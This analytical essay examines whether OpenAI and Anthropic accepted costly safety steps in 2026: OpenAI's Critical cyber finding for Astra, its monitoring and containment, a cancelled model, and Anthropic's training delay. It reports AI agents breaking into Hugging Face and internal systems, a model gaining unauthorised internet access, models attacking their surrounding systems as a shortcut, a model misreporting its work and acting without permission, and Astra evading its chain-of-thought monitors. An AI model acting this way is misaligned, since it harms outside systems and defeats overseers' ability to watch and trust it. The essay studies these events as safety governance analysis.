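Less than six months after Karnofsky made that prediction, OpenAI slowed work on its most capable model and cited its safety framework as a reason. In September it cancelled the release of a finished model, and in November Anthropic said it had put off training its next model. If the two companies had been cautious in 2025 only because caution required little sacrifice, we would expect them to have tried to avoid each of these steps.

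Several developments in 2026 could each have made it harder for frontier AI companies to carry on as before. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. By the end of the year, the companies also faced lawsuits, new bills in Congress and, in Anthropic's case, public shareholders.

### How OpenAI reached its Critical finding

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown software flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

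On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

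OpenAI compared these steps to its biology announcement of June 2025. The wording was similar, but the burden was different. In 2025, OpenAI mainly had to protect products for outside users, and many of the safeguards were already running. In August 2026, it had to protect Astra and OpenAI's research environment from each other, so it interrupted its own researchers.

Read strictly, the framework didn't yet require OpenAI to slow the release. The duty to protect a model during development begins when the model reaches Critical, and OpenAI had said only that this one might have. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless described the slowdown as something the framework required. OpenAI had also been unsure whether ChatGPT agent had reached a threshold and had acted as if it had, but doing so was much less of a burden then.

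On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced, without the company's earlier qualification, that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had never before designated a model at that level.

The evidence was much more direct than the companies' evidence in biology. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacking known flaws, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have remembered published flaws. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two unreported flaws during the test.

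OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and an operating system. A reluctant company could have argued that these fall short of "many" critical systems or of flaws at "all severity levels", but OpenAI did not.

OpenAI judged Astra to be below Critical in biology. The model scored below the warning score on all four of the current tests. On one, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a warning score of 0.600, and on the other three it fell much further short. OpenAI chose the warning scores itself, with advice from outside experts, and called them preliminary. The results give no sign that OpenAI was avoiding a Critical finding, but it will have a lot of discretion if a later model scores close to one of the warning scores.

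### What the delay cost

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the expense and delays on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra projects remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

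The framework was only part of the reason for this slowdown. When OpenAI first described the two-week pause, it cited both the break-in and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the two together. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote more specifically that it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its systems. It put its largest run on hold because it wanted both better security and more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding.

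The new monitoring also came from two requirements. The first covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not they are Critical. OpenAI added the second on 7 August, requiring monitoring of Astra whenever anyone used the model with tools. Detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

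OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too broad because the estimate excludes unmonitored computing. If OpenAI spent $100 million running the monitored models, monitoring would cost about another $20 million.

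Anthropic's first published classifiers had a similar overhead, and its researchers cut it to roughly 1 per cent within about a year. OpenAI may find it harder to match that reduction. Its system already begins with detectors that use little compute, and its investigators have to follow long sequences of actions, which is more difficult than blocking a recipe for a toxin.

### The terms of release

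OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical and two days after finding that it was. On the day OpenAI announced the finding, it also said that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Ordinary users got a restricted model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that they could use it for defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but that safeguards blocked them from creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced features first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

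Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these limits might also slow or stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for businesses using the model through their own software, the task would stop. OpenAI also monitored all outside use of the model with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

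In return, OpenAI could show improvements. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the July break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems as a shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that passing such tests without failures doesn't prove a model is reliable.

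Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it called monitoring a second layer behind good training. But the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decided that they did even though monitoring was getting weaker.

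### A framework under revision

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework during the same weeks. In August it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current document and covered training as well as release. As with Anthropic's footnote of May 2025, a company was changing its rules just as a model tested them, but OpenAI's practice became stricter.

Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. The model that escaped wasn't being watched in this way because the company had underestimated it, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters in Constantin's account. By September, OpenAI was monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and a new model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. (Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.)

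On 28 September the company said it should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the eventual aim as a "safety case", a structured argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) a role in assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. That month it also set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

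OpenAI has been slower to commit to its new measures in writing than to adopt them. In late September it was still "working on a framework" to write these rules down, and it does not appear to have published a finished replacement by the end of November. Until it does, it can relax most of the new measures without breaking its published Preparedness Framework. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, so a stricter Preparedness Framework might not give regulators much more to enforce.

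### The model OpenAI didn't release

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model wrote better than its predecessor and could finish more difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

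Neither report mentions a capability threshold, but there may be an indirect connection. OpenAI had written four weeks earlier that models with Astra's hacking ability needed "a very high standard for alignment". If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking, the Critical level would have raised the alignment standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. OpenAI hasn't said that this was the reason.

Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company had already spent the money to train it and couldn't get that back by releasing it. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it lost perhaps six weeks of sales of an improved version. That loss matters in this market, but it is small compared with going a year without a new model.

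There was also a commercial case for cancelling the release. Businesses won't readily trust an agent that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions. A dangerous biology capability hardly matters to most customers, but this misbehaviour would have caused them trouble. A developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same decision.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company delayed it to address safety and security concerns, but chief executive Dario Amodei stressed that the decision was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it.

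No threshold seems to have required the delay. Lotz doesn't mention one, and Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause in February. It's also hard to say how long the delay was, because the announcement ruled out training before January without giving the date it would otherwise have started. During the delay, the company could presumably use its computers for other research or for customers.

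Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

A 14-day wait slows development proportionally more when research is moving faster. If a company needs 120 days to get from one model to the next, the wait lengthens that by about 12 per cent at most. If AI cut the cycle to 28 days, the same wait could lengthen it by half. Anthropic has accepted a rule that slows it little now and would slow it much more in the situation the rule is meant for, although the rule is experimental and therefore easy to drop.

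In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He argues for slowing down enough to steer. He also explains one way the "race to the top" works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, an advantage in hiring offsets part of what a developer loses by delaying.

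### What else had changed

The companies gave several different reasons for these steps, and a capability threshold clearly accounts for only one of them.

| Step | Stated reason | Did a threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Hardening its systems after the break-in | No |
| Pause on Astra work that missed the new security rules | Astra might be Critical | Not strictly before 1 September; yes after that |
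| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | Better security and more evidence of alignment | Unclear |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | None named |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Safety and security concerns | None named |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Limiting the speed of self-improvement | None named |

The biggest complication is the break-in, which happened weeks before OpenAI's August announcement and directly caused some of the costs. OpenAI said that Astra took no part, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated another unreleased model that did. Lotz adds that OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic also had reason for concern, having said in the summer that its models had breached real systems during tests.

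The lawsuits came too late to explain OpenAI's decisions, unless its lawyers anticipated them. On 16 November, California sued over the break-in, long after the Astra pause and the GPT-6.1 cancellation. Anthropic made its announcement two weeks after that suit, in the same month that four non-profit groups sued it and other developers.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, was already pending in August. It would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI's 35-second cut-off is the sort of ability the bill describes. Both companies were also campaigning for rules that would slow all developers. In September OpenAI promised to work for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop", and Amodei proposed in his essay a law to pace frontier development. A company that has already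 slowed down could regain some lost ground if such a law then binds its rivals.

In August both companies were preparing for stock-market listings, which could have made them either more or less cautious. Investors dislike delays, but they also dislike seeing a company's product attack another company. Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November, the Associated Press reported, so by the time it announced the delay it had raised a great deal of money and could withstand losing some time.

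A delay hurts a developer most when its rivals aren't delaying. OpenAI slowed down in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to keep going, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. OpenAI therefore took a real competitive risk. Anthropic took a smaller one in November, when OpenAI had already slowed down more than once and OpenAI's leaders were calling for limits themselves.

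### The price of carrying on

The Astra case contradicts the strict version of the cost explanation, in which companies accept a threshold only when the safeguards require almost no sacrifice. On 7 August OpenAI's results were preliminary, its framework let it wait for better ones, and a rival wasn't slowing down, but OpenAI still stopped work that mattered to it.

A looser version still holds, in which companies weigh the losses from precaution against the losses from going without it. In the earlier decision model, which uses invented figures, a one-month delay is worthwhile once the chance of a crossing passes 13 per cent, and OpenAI must have put Astra's chance well above that. The break-in will also have raised the developer's own expected loss. If that loss doubled, even a year's delay, which was not worthwhile at any probability on the original figures, would be worthwhile once the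 chance of a crossing passed 62 per cent.

The loss to developers had probably risen more in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer might bear little of the harm from a novice's biological weapon. But an agent that escapes during testing leaves records that lead back to its developer, and the developer's own computers may be among its first targets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its internal research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Tighter containment protected OpenAI itself, so even a selfish company has a reason to pay for it.

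Sceptics can fairly say that this wasn't precaution, since OpenAI added much of the monitoring after a model had done harm. They can also cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Critics who think AI companies publicise danger to sell their models also have some new evidence. OpenAI presented its first Critical model to the public with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and a warning that a model can break into hardened systems does advertise its skill. But a company that wanted only the publicity could have had it without stopping its own research.

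Sceptics have a better argument in the timing of OpenAI's finding. While the safeguards for Astra were unfinished, OpenAI said only that the model might be Critical. It concluded that Astra was definitely Critical on the same day it declared the safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later. The innocent explanation is that testing and engineering took about equally long, and that OpenAI had little to gain by delaying the finding because it had already accepted the restrictions in August. Still, OpenAI has not yet had to tell the public that a model is definitely Critical while its safeguards are unfinished.
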